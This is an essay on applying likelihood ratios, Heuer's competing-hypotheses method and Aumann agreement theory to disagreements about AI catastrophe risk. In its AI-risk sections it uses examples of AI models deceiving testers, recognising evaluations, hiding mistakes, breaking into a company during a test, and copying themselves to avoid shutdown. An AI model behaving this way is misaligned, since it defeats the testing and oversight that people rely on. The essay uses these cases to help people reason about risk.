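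A small network with one or two shared causes may be enough, since the answer depends mostly on them. With three reports of deception, lowering the probability of the shared flaw from 30% to 10% raises the ratio from 2.2 to 5.6, and lowering it to 1% raises it to 47. Two people who disagree over the three results could then argue about how often such a flaw occurs, and look for past tests that had one.

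## Setting the evidence out in a table of competing hypotheses

Someone with several hypotheses and a dozen pieces of evidence needs to lay them out so that other people can check the reasoning. American and British intelligence agencies teach a method for this called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Its inventor, Richards Heuer, wrote articles on the psychology of analysis for the CIA from 1978 to 1986, which he collected and updated in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999).

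### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence fits it. It usually does, but they don't notice that it fits other answers too. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* therefore tells analysts to compare all the answers at once:

1. List the possible hypotheses, ideally in a group of people with different views.
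2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things you would expect to see but haven't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them.
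6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, including the unlikely ones.
8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

In the third step, which Heuer considered perhaps the most important, the analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and works across its row, asking how well it fits each hypothesis. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A fever is evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to help a doctor identify the illness, because many illnesses cause fever.

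Heuer uses made-up evidence to work through the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein about his intentions has no diagnostic value, since he might say anything regardless of his plans. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing an attack.

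In the fifth step the analyst works down the columns and counts the marks against each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely. Heuer gives little weight to the marks in favour, because anyone can list many facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas a single clear contradiction may be enough to reject one. He calls the result "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and he tells analysts to overrule the table if they think it has left something out.

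### Replacing the marks with likelihoods

Heuer mentions that analysts can put a likelihood in each cell instead of a mark. A row is diagnostic if its likelihoods differ, and deleting a row with the same likelihood in every column changes nothing. Most of Heuer's method therefore carries over to likelihood ratios without difficulty. The exception is the counting of marks, as an invented case with two hypotheses, A and B, shows:

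| | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Item 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Item 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Item 4 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1/40 |
| All four, if independent | 0.005 | 0.026 | 1/5 |

If a likelihood below 0.5 counts as inconsistent, A has one mark against it and B has four, so an analyst who counts marks will choose A. But the evidence favours B by 5 to 1, because item 4 was almost impossible under A and nothing that happened was very surprising under B. Many analysts now score inconsistent evidence as −1 and highly inconsistent evidence as −2, but this finer scale doesn't help much, since it gives A −2 and B −4.

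Counting does work in one situation. Suppose every consistent cell has the same likelihood $a$ and every inconsistent cell has the same lower likelihood $b$. A hypothesis with $m$ marks against it among $n$ independent items then has a total likelihood of

$$a^{\,n-m}\, b^{\,m} = a^n \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^m$$

If each mark against a hypothesis multiplies its likelihood by the same fraction, the hypothesis with the fewest marks has the highest likelihood. This rule fails when one mark represents a mild surprise and another a near impossibility.

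The cut-off between consistent and inconsistent is also a problem, because a very specific report, like the one about candied flowers in Edwards's military simulation, can get a mark in every column.

Ignoring the favourable evidence is a separate mistake. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, compare a hypothesis scored 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 with one scored 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. An analyst who adds up only the negative scores will prefer the second, although it has little evidence in its favour. If the five possible scores from −2 to 2 stand for likelihoods of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the evidence favours the first by 2.5 to 1.

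They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but hardly any single observation could refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon". They also show that three analysts who agree about the evidence can still rank the hypotheses in three different ways if they disagree about when "inconsistent" becomes "highly inconsistent". For example, five items might count mildly against one hypothesis, for a total of −5, while three stronger items count against its rival. Depending on the analyst's threshold, the rival's total is −6, −5 or −3, which puts it behind, level or ahead.

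### What happened when researchers tested it

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. (The team republished the study in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.) The researchers asked 24 employees of a research company to explain the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman who rammed the powder bags in too hard, a spark from friction, and a bomb planted by a suicidal gun captain.

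Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three causes after each round. Half filled in an ACH table as they went, while the others rated the evidence only at the end. The researchers checked whether people who were confident in a cause rated the next round of evidence as more favourable to it.

The table helped only some participants. Among the 12 people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the 12 with experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each comparison was between groups of five and seven people, so even the large effect on beginners needs repeating. ACH also didn't make people significantly more willing to abandon the hypothesis they first favoured. Nobody has established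 what caused the explosion, so the study couldn't show whether ACH led people to the right answer.

Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a correct answer, after training half of them in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and telling that half to use it. The task was to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts learned each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and which of these traits the man had, so they had every prior and every likelihood. Assuming that the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

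Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the written notes from the same experiment, so the two papers are one test of ACH and not two:

| | Analysts using ACH | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total probability given to the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
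| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between the rated and true usefulness of each trait | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in average error could be due to chance, and random answers would have had an error of 33 points. ACH made people much better at recognising which traits were useful, but it didn't make their probabilities more accurate. This resembles the finding from the poker chip experiments that people may understand each piece of evidence and still combine the pieces badly.

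Counting inconsistency marks could not have solved the problem. If a likelihood below 50% counts as inconsistent, the Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five marks each, and the Dengo have seven. Four fifths of the ACH group reported ties, compared with about a fifth of the others.

Multiplying the likelihoods correctly isn't enough either, because the evidence by itself slightly favours the Acanda over the Conda, by 1.09 to 1. The Acanda are the least probable tribe overall only because they make up 5% of the population and the Conda 30%. A reader who treated a perfect table of likelihoods as the final answer would therefore have picked the least probable of the four tribes. Heuer's matrix has no row for priors, and few of the analysts who used it remembered to account for them.

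Only five of the 25 trained analysts counted just the inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The British defence ministry's handbook also departs from Heuer. It rightly has analysts ask how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, but then has them turn the answers into scores and add these up, when likelihoods need to be multiplied. In the case of A and B, the likelihoods add up to 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B, which again favours the wrong hypothesis.

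Other tests have also been discouraging. The version of ACH that the UK's Cabinet Office taught did not significantly reduce confirmation bias in an experiment modelled on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants favoured evidence of innocence whether or not they used ACH, so there was no bias towards guilt to correct. They also don't seem to have applied the method properly.

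### Adjusting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements by correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. Four probabilities that cover every possibility must add up to 100%. If an analyst says 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the closest set that adds up to 100% is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15 and removed almost all of the difference between the ACH group and the others. Dividing each answer by the total instead gave a slightly lower average error of 13 points.

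Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% lower than at the start. Most of this gain came from the first three analysts. But averaging random numbers reduced their error by about as much, so the analysts' error fell mostly because averages avoid extremes. Averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not do. The analysts evidently knew something about which tribes were more likely, and averaging helped reveal it.

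### Replies from the method's defenders

Mandel and colleagues expect defenders of ACH to object that real intelligence problems are never so tidy. They agree, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This answer is only partly convincing, because the experiment gave the analysts all four hypotheses. Heuer thought that people are especially poor at thinking of hypotheses, and ACH might help with that, but this task could not test whether it does.

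Another reply is that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities. But the rankings were no better. Their average correlation with the correct order was 0.29 for the ACH group and 0.24 for the others, and only one of the 25 people using ACH got the whole order right. Defenders also say that agencies can't do nothing about bias. Mandel and colleagues answer that agencies could adjust and average their analysts' probabilities, and that analysts left to themselves did at least as well as those who used ACH.

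Heuer never promised that the table would give correct answers, but he valued it partly as an audit trail that would show how an analyst reached a conclusion and exactly where a colleague disagreed. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this too. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised table, while all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check reached conclusions that matched their earlier working. Dhami and colleagues also note that there is little evidence on whether ACH helps groups understand their differences. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, makes the more basic objection that Heuer offered psychological tricks without a theory of what makes an inference good.

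Likelihoods supply part of that theory and a rule for combining the rows. The experiments are a good reason to stop counting marks and let a computer do the arithmetic, but they don't show that a table of likelihoods would be accurate, because the analysts in the tribe experiment did not have to estimate their own likelihoods.

### A table for AI risk

The essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that biases matter more where there is less direct evidence, as in AI alignment research. If so, people debating AI risk need something that makes them consider the hypotheses they don't believe.

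*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses language models to sort what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. The disagreement about existential risk was mainly about causes, in particular whether complex systems do what their designers intend or develop behaviour of their own. Differences in moral values mattered little. The paper doesn't report how probable either camp thinks the evidence would be if the other were right.

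The table below, in Heuer's style, has four hypotheses and one item from each of four kinds of evidence. The likelihoods are invented for illustration. Each one is conditional on the evidence in the rows above it, because the rows are not independent.

| Evidence | Takeover by misaligned AI | Catastrophe through misuse | Alignment is hard but solved | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results: a leading company shelves a model that is less honest than the one before | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
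| Incidents: AI agents in a test break into another company | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Theoretical arguments: the case that capable AI would seek power survives years of criticism | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alignment research: after more training, the next model does about as well on most tests as the one before the shelved model | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All four together | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.151 | 0.009 |

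Taken together, the evidence is 15 times as probable under takeover as under "alignment is easy", but slightly less probable under takeover than under "alignment is hard but solved". For example, the theoretical arguments count against alignment being easy, but they don't help decide whether people will solve the problem if it is hard. They therefore give someone who already thinks alignment is hard no reason to change their p(doom).

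If we only counted the marks below 0.5 in the same table, takeover would have none, "hard but solved" would have one, and misuse and "easy" would tie with two each, although the evidence favours misuse over "easy" by more than 5 to 1.

The table also shows changes of mind that a p(doom) conceals. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that alignment is easy and accepts all of these likelihoods:

| | Before | After |
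|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe through misuse | 1% | 2% |
| Alignment is hard but solved | 8% | 55% |
| Alignment is easy | 90% | 37% |
| p(doom) | 2% | 8% |

The sceptic no longer believes that alignment is probably easy, and now expects a good outcome mainly because people will do difficult work. Someone who saw only the p(doom) would think the sceptic had just become a little more worried. The change should greatly affect the sceptic's view of spending on alignment research.

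Heuer's sixth step is to look for the cells that decide the result. Here the most doubtful one is the 0.5 for the retrained model under takeover. Heuer warned analysts not to dismiss deception by an opponent just because they see no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. His example is India's 1998 nuclear test. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon, but it should have asked whether it would see any if India was hiding its preparations.

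The same question applies to an AI model that passes its tests after more training. A model with dangerous aims might have learned to be honest, or it might have learned what the testers look for. Anyone who thinks the second is more likely could raise the 0.5 to 0.9. The evidence would then favour takeover over "hard but solved" by 1.6 to 1, and the sceptic would end at 13% instead of 8%. This cell is especially worth debating because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.

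The table leaves out slow progress, a gradual loss of control and anything nobody has thought of, and each column averages over many different scenarios. Heuer found that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable, so only a few more columns can be added.

In the tribe experiment, the probabilities people gave to the separate tribes added up to much more than those they gave to the groups containing them, and the ACH group made this mistake somewhat more than the others. Someone asked for separate priors on takeover, misuse and each other kind of disaster will probably do the same and end up with an inflated p(doom). The simplest safeguard is to make the priors add up to 100% before multiplying them by anything.

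## Exchanging probabilities or likelihood ratios with someone who disagrees

Filling in a table of likelihoods takes work, and two people who disagree about AI risk might hope to skip it by telling each other their p(doom)s. In principle this can be enough. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event if they meet these conditions:

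- They have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- They both update by Bayes' rule.
- Their posteriors are common knowledge, so each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Their posteriors must then be equal, even if they have seen completely different evidence and neither has any idea what the other saw.

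### Why the posteriors must be equal

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson give an intuitive version of the proof in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). Their example is two witnesses arguing about the age of a car, but the argument works for any event. Suppose it were common knowledge that Ann says 10% and Ben says 30%. Ann may have seen very different things in the various situations that fit this common knowledge, but she ends up at 10% in all of them. If she knew only that one of these situations was the true one, she would also say 10%, because the average of many 10%s is 10%. By the same reasoning, Ben would say 30% if he knew only that. But then the two would have the same prior and the same information and still give different answers, which is impossible.

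Ann and Ben don't make their posteriors common knowledge just by telling each other a number. When Ann says she is at 10%, Ben learns something about her evidence and changes his estimate, so his 30% is already out of date.

### Announcing posteriors in turn

The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two people with a common prior will eventually agree if they take turns announcing their posteriors and revise them after each announcement, provided there are only finitely many things each could have seen.

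Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether a model is deceptive. Each runs a private test with three possible results, and both know how often the results occur together. The table, adapted from an example in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), *Rational Dialogues*, divides the possibilities into 80 equally likely cases. Each cell shows how many cases have that pair of results, and in how many of those the model is deceptive:

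| | Ben gets result 1 | Ben gets result 2 | Ben gets result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets result 1 | 9 of 12 | no cases | 0 of 24 |
| Ann gets result 2 | no cases | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Ann gets result 3 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | no cases |

The model is deceptive in 20 of the 80 cases, so Ann and Ben both start at 25%. Suppose both get result 1. Ann looks along her row, finds 9 deceptive cases out of 36, and announces 25%. Ben learns nothing from this, because either of her other results would also have left her at 25%. Ben looks down his column, also finds 9 out of 36, and announces 25%.

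They seem to agree, but Ann can work out Ben's result from his announcement. Result 2 would have made him certain that the model was deceptive, and result 3 would have made him certain that it wasn't, so he must have got result 1. That leaves only the 12 cases in the top left cell, and Ann announces 75%. Result 3 would have taken her to 0%, so Ben can now tell that she got result 1 too, and he also moves to 75%.

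If Ann and Ben had shared their test results at the start, they would have reached the same answer. If they had exchanged likelihood ratios and multiplied them, they would have stayed at 25%, since each result on its own has a ratio of 1. Announcing posteriors worked because Ann knew the whole table and could work out what Ben's posterior implied about his test.

The process can take a long time. For any number of rounds, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which two rational people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round and then suddenly agree. Their later paper proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the beginning of a rational one, as long as nobody claims to be 100% certain either way. So if two people keep repeating "20%" and "0.12%" to each other, that doesn't prove either is irrational. This is a weak defence of real arguments,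 though, because the proof shows only that some prior and set of possible observations would fit the exchange, not that they are at all likely.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that honest people might disagree simply because agreeing would take too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, found that this isn't so. For two people with a common prior to get within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, they need to exchange at most about

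$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

messages, ignoring a constant factor. Getting within 10 percentage points with 90% probability takes on the order of a thousand messages, whether the two know ten relevant facts or ten million. Each message can also be very short. Two bits are enough.

Ten percentage points is a poor standard for p(doom), however, since it would count 0.12% and 10% as agreement. Getting within a tenth of a point would raise the bound to about ten million messages. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, similarly point out that two people who put the probability of a catastrophe at $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-2}$ agree closely if we look only at the difference between the two numbers. They show that Aaronson's result also holds for other measures of disagreement, including one that treats this pair as far apart. The number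 of messages still doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

Aaronson also points out how different these exchanges are from ordinary conversation. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect his next figure to be 90% on average, perhaps 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows, rather than the 10% or 15% he might politely move to in ordinary conversation. Her 90% already takes his 5% into account, so if she could predict that his evidence would pull the answer down, she should have lowered her own figure first. Likewise, someone who has heard a sceptic's 0.12% and still says 20% should expect the sceptic's reply to average 20%, though hardly anyone in the AI debate would expect that.

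### When the ratio adds nothing

A listener who knows the speaker's prior can work out the likelihood ratio from the posterior, as the first section's coin example showed. Reporting the ratio then only saves the listener a division, even if the two people's priors differ.

Reporting likelihood ratios is least useful in the situation Aumann's theorem covers, where two people know that they share a prior and can exchange posteriors instead. The theorem doesn't apply to people with different priors, who may never agree on a posterior. If one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, and both see the same evidence, repeating their posteriors gives neither a reason to move. If they also report the likelihood ratio, they can at least see that they agree about the evidence.

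### Two coins that match

Sometimes people learn nothing by exchanging either posteriors or likelihood ratios. Suppose Ann and Ben each flip a fair coin in private, and the hypothesis is that the two coins match. Ann sees heads. The coins match if Ben also got heads, which has a probability of 50%, so her posterior is the same as her prior. Her likelihood ratio is 1, since she would see heads half the time whether or not the coins match. Ben is in the same position, so exchanging these numbers doesn't help either of them. If Ann instead tells Ben that she saw heads, he can work out whether the coins match.

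This follows from the chain rule in the section on overlapping evidence. Ben's coin has a likelihood ratio of 1 by itself, but once we know that Ann's coin came up heads, Ben's must be heads if the coins match and tails if they don't.

Frongillo and colleagues use this example to show that people can agree without being right. They call evidence complementary when each piece is worth more to someone who has the other, as here, and substitutable when each piece is worth less, as with two news reports about one incident. They prove that if two people's evidence is substitutable at every stage of the conversation, then once their figures are close to each other, those figures are also close to what they would believe if they shared all their evidence.

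Evidence about AI is probably a mixture of both kinds. News reports overlap heavily, so people who have read different newspapers may lose little by exchanging only figures. Technical knowledge is more often complementary. One engineer might know that a model began hiding its mistakes on 3 March, and another that the company changed the model's instructions that day. The second fact is almost no evidence about whether the model is deceptive by nature until someone combines it with the first.

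Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call cases like the matching coins rare, which is true in a mathematical sense. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong explains this with dice. If Alex and Bella each roll a fair die and want to know whether the numbers match, each gives a match a probability of one sixth, whatever they roll. But if the dice are slightly unfair, so that each number has a different probability between 16.4% and 17.0%, Alex's posterior reveals his roll. If six has a probability of 17.0%, for example, Bella knows that he rolled a six when he announces 17.0%. Almost any change to the fair dice's probabilities would make the posteriors reveal the rolls.

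This doesn't help much with p(doom), because it depends on people reporting exact figures. If Alex rounded to the nearest whole percentage, a six would look the same as a three, a four or a five. People usually round a p(doom) to about 1%, 5% or 10%, which removes the small differences that would reveal what they had seen. They also don't know everything the other person might have seen.

The review's other example concerns overlapping evidence. A coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, so they may have seen the same one. Both see heads and are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. After Abigail announces her 90%, Benjamin moves only to 94%, because there is an even chance that they saw the same flip. If they compared notes,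 they would learn whether to stay at 90% or go to 99%. Exchanging likelihood ratios wouldn't settle this either, because both would report a ratio of nine whether or not they saw the same flip.

Wei Dai, in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, concludes from the mathematics that Aumann's theorem matters less in practice than it seems to. The most obvious way for two people to achieve common knowledge is to tell each other everything they know, and then it's clear without the theorem that they will agree. Exchanging posteriors does the same thing indirectly, because each person has to deduce what the other has seen. This requires knowing exactly what the other might have seen, and a single mistake ruins all the later deductions. Dai thinks it's much easier for people to share their evidence.

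A commenter replied that Aaronson had shown how little information people need to exchange to agree. Dai answered that the calculations would still be impractical for humans, most of whom can't multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. Aaronson's own figures support Dai. His method for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in $1/(\delta^3 \varepsilon^6)$. That exponent is about a billion for the modest standard of agreeing to within 10 points with 90% probability, and Aaronson says the method is not yet practical.

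### Rules for pooling opinions

People who hear an opinion without the evidence behind it could use a simple rule to combine it with their own. The most familiar rule is averaging. Another is upco, short for "updating on the credences of others" (a credence is someone's probability for a claim), which in its simplest form multiplies the two people's odds. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a family of rules of this kind, which agree with Bayes' rule under certain assumptions about how the other person's opinion depends on the truth.

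Upco has two advantages over averaging. First, the order in which a person hears opinions makes no difference. Someone who starts at 50% and averages with a person at 20% and then with one at 80% ends at 57.5%, but in the reverse order ends at 42.5%. Upco gives 50% either way. Second, upco allows what Easwaran and colleagues call synergy, where two opinions that point the same way support each other. If one person says 60% and another 70%, upco gives 78%. An average can never exceed the higher of the two figures, which Easwaran and colleagues count against averaging.

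They are right that synergy is desirable, and the coin example shows it. Jane at 65% and James at 39% should together be at 83%. But upco doesn't reach that figure. The table also includes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product, and a case where two people have no evidence at all and simply say that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six:

| Rule | Jane says 65%, James says 39% | Two people say 17% for a six |
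|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 52% | 17% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 52% | 17% |
| Upco (product of the odds) | 55% | 4% |
| Product of the ratios, with the prior applied once | 83% | 17% |

Only the last rule gets both cases right. Upco's answer for Jane and James is too low because multiplying posterior odds counts the low prior twice. For two people, dividing upco's odds by the prior odds corrects this.

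The error grows with the number of people. Suppose ten people each flip the coin five times and, like James, get four heads and a tail. All ten have evidence that the coin is unfair, and together they should be more than 99.9% sure of it. But since each of them gives only a 39% probability that the coin is unfair, upco treats each probability as evidence that it is fair, and the combined probability that it is unfair falls to 1%.

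Upco gives the right answer if everyone started at 50%, because multiplying by prior odds of 1 any number of times doesn't change the result. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss a broader version of this, in which upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about an objective chance, such as a coin's bias. For example, suppose Jane and James had both started by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each reported a full curve showing how probable every bias now was. Multiplying the two curves would give the correct curve for all ten flips, since a flat prior doesn't favour any bias however many times it is applied.

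Nobody has a comparable neutral starting point for AI catastrophe. Under upco, someone at 1% who hears a respected researcher say 50% doesn't move at all, because upco treats odds of 1 as no evidence. But if the researcher also started at 1%, they needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%, and a listener who hadn't seen any of that evidence should move to 50% as well. Upco also gives the 4.2% in Lohn's example of two experts at 15% and 20%, so that figure has the same weakness.

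### Do people have to share a prior?

All of these results depend on a common prior, and many economists doubt that people have one. In the best-known objection, Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that a common prior would make public disagreement impossible, yet rational people seem to disagree in public all the time. The paper *Public Disagreement* therefore models people whose priors and information both differ.

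Defenders of the common prior assumption, including Aumann, hold that differences in belief should come only from differences in information. On this view, it would be disturbing if two jurors who had heard all the same evidence and arguments still disagreed because of something in their personalities. Aaronson argues that if two people's priors seem to differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their careers, friends or kindergarten teachers. They had the same prior before that influence, so the difference is really one of experience, which they could treat as information. Tracing the causes back far enough leads to their genes, and it's not clear why anyone should trust an opinion they hold only because of their genes.

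Hanson (2006) made this argument formally in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, which found that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Suppose a worried person picked up a high prior for AI catastrophe by joining a circle of friends who discussed it, and a sceptic picked up a low one in an economics department. If both accept that they could easily have swapped places, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is, neither has a good reason to prefer their own prior.

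The argument gives the worried person and the sceptic a reason to change their priors, but it doesn't determine which of the many priors between 0.12% and 20% they should agree on. Either of them might also deny that the swap is irrelevant. For example, the sceptic could say that economists learn how often people have wrongly predicted disaster from new technology. But that is evidence, and the sceptic can share it with the worried person and give it a likelihood ratio.

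Even a common prior may not be enough to guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that Aumann's proof relies on assumptions missing from Aumann's statement of the theorem. Lederman builds models in which people share a prior, update correctly, and have common knowledge of one another's posteriors, but still disagree. This can happen if, for example, it isn't common knowledge which prior they share or that everyone updates by Bayes' rule. His motivating examples are scientists who have debated for decades and jurors who have discussed a verdict at length.

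The first of these gaps matters for p(doom) because two researchers might have the same prior without knowing it. When one hears that the other is at 2%, they can't tell whether the reason is reassuring evidence or a more sceptical prior, and only the evidence should change their mind. Stating the prior and the likelihood ratio removes this doubt, so the proposal can be useful even to people whose priors are the same.

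### Whether persistent disagreement is honest

Cowen and Hanson draw a harsher conclusion, that typical disagreements are not honest. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break the standards of rationality they expect others to follow, even if nobody lies.

Cowen and Hanson argue that Aumann's result survives when its conditions are relaxed. If there is a small chance that Ann misheard Ben, for example, their figures can differ only by a correspondingly small amount. Real disagreements are much larger and last much longer, and people can usually predict that someone whose last estimate was higher or lower than theirs will differ in the same direction next time. Cowen and Hanson therefore look for an explanation in people's priors. Genes can't contain an opinion on every topic, but they could contain the belief that one reasons better than other people. Together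 with random influences, such as how someone first heard about a subject, this belief could produce endless disagreements.

There is some evidence that people think this way. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People criticise this tendency in others, for instance when a judge hears a case they have an interest in. People who have it themselves are breaking their own rule, and Cowen and Hanson think self-deception keeps them from noticing.

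Dai's and Lederman's points weaken the first step, because they show how honest people could fail to agree without overrating themselves. It's not surprising if two people with thousands of relevant facts between them still disagree after talking for an hour. "Dishonest" also seems too strong a word for a bias that someone sincerely fails to notice. But Cowen and Hanson still pose a good challenge to the AI debate. A sceptic who hears that many well-informed people put p(doom) at 20%, and doesn't change their own estimate at all, must think either that those people have no evidence the sceptic lacks or that they reason badly. The same applies to a worried person who ignores the sceptics. Either belief may be true, but whoever holds it needs to support it.

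People often reply that their side has better judgement, either because AI researchers know the systems or because forecasters have track records on other questions. But a known difference in ability shouldn't cause a disagreement. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, both should give more weight to what Mary saw. If they disagree about who sees better, Cowen and Hanson say, they should pool their information on that too. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, suggests that many disputes come down to who makes larger errors. He considers people who would like to be perfect Bayesians but can't do all the calculations. If their estimates pass some simple consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about how large their average errors are. If the AI debate is like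 this, sharing more news would do little to settle it, because the two sides really disagree about whose thinking is less reliable.

Deferring too quickly has drawbacks too. Academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest and might paralyse them with self-doubt. People who adopt one another's figures also lose the benefit of averaging separate judgements, so a researcher should settle on a likelihood ratio before deciding how far to defer.

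### Trading p(doom) figures

People who publish the same p(doom) usually don't argue about it the way people with different ones do, though they may have just as much to learn from each other. Suppose two people both started at 1%, saw separate evidence, and are now both at 10%. Each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, so after combining it they should both be at about 55%. If instead they both started at 10% and have seen no evidence, they should stay there.

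The worried and sceptical camps from the first section exchanged arguments for weeks without reaching agreement. Their p(doom)s don't show why, but likelihood ratios for a shared list of evidence would help narrow down the reason. If the two camps gave similar ratios, most of their disagreement would be about priors, or about older arguments that the list left out. If they gave different ratios for evidence that both had examined, they would disagree about how to interpret it, perhaps because they expect different kinds of catastrophe, as readers X and Y did. If their ratios moved closer together as they explained what they knew, they had lacked information, and it would be worth talking for longer.

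Sharing evidence is better than sharing a ratio, but it takes time, and nobody can share everything that shaped their view. A reasonable order is to exchange p(doom)s to see whether there is a large gap, then priors and ratios to see where it comes from, and then the few pieces of evidence with the most extreme ratios. The last step should also include facts that seem neutral to the speaker but might matter to the listener. For example, an engineer who knows only the date on which a company changed a model's instructions would give that date a ratio of about 1, and so would leave it off a list ranked by ratio.

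Sometimes people can't share the evidence. An employee who saw the test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have signed an agreement not to describe them. Outsiders would learn much more from a ratio of 3, with a statement that it covers only unpublished results, than from the employee's p(doom). They would still have to trust the employee's judgement, and ratios from several employees who saw the same results should count for little more than one.

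## Measuring updates in advance with conditional forecasts

People who compare likelihood ratios after an event may choose ratios that fit what they already believed. They can avoid this by saying beforehand how far each possible result would move them. People in the AI debate look for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered soon and whose answers would change someone's probability of a more distant event. To measure a crux, researchers ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities for one event assuming another has happened.

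### From three forecasts to a likelihood ratio

A forecaster has to give three numbers: the probability of a catastrophe, the probability that the crux happens, and the probability of a catastrophe if it does. Suppose Alice has a p(doom) of 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and her p(doom) would rise to 28% if one did. Since expected updates cancel out, her p(doom) if no AI does this must be

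$$\frac{0.20 - 0.35 \times 0.28}{0.65} = 15.7\%$$

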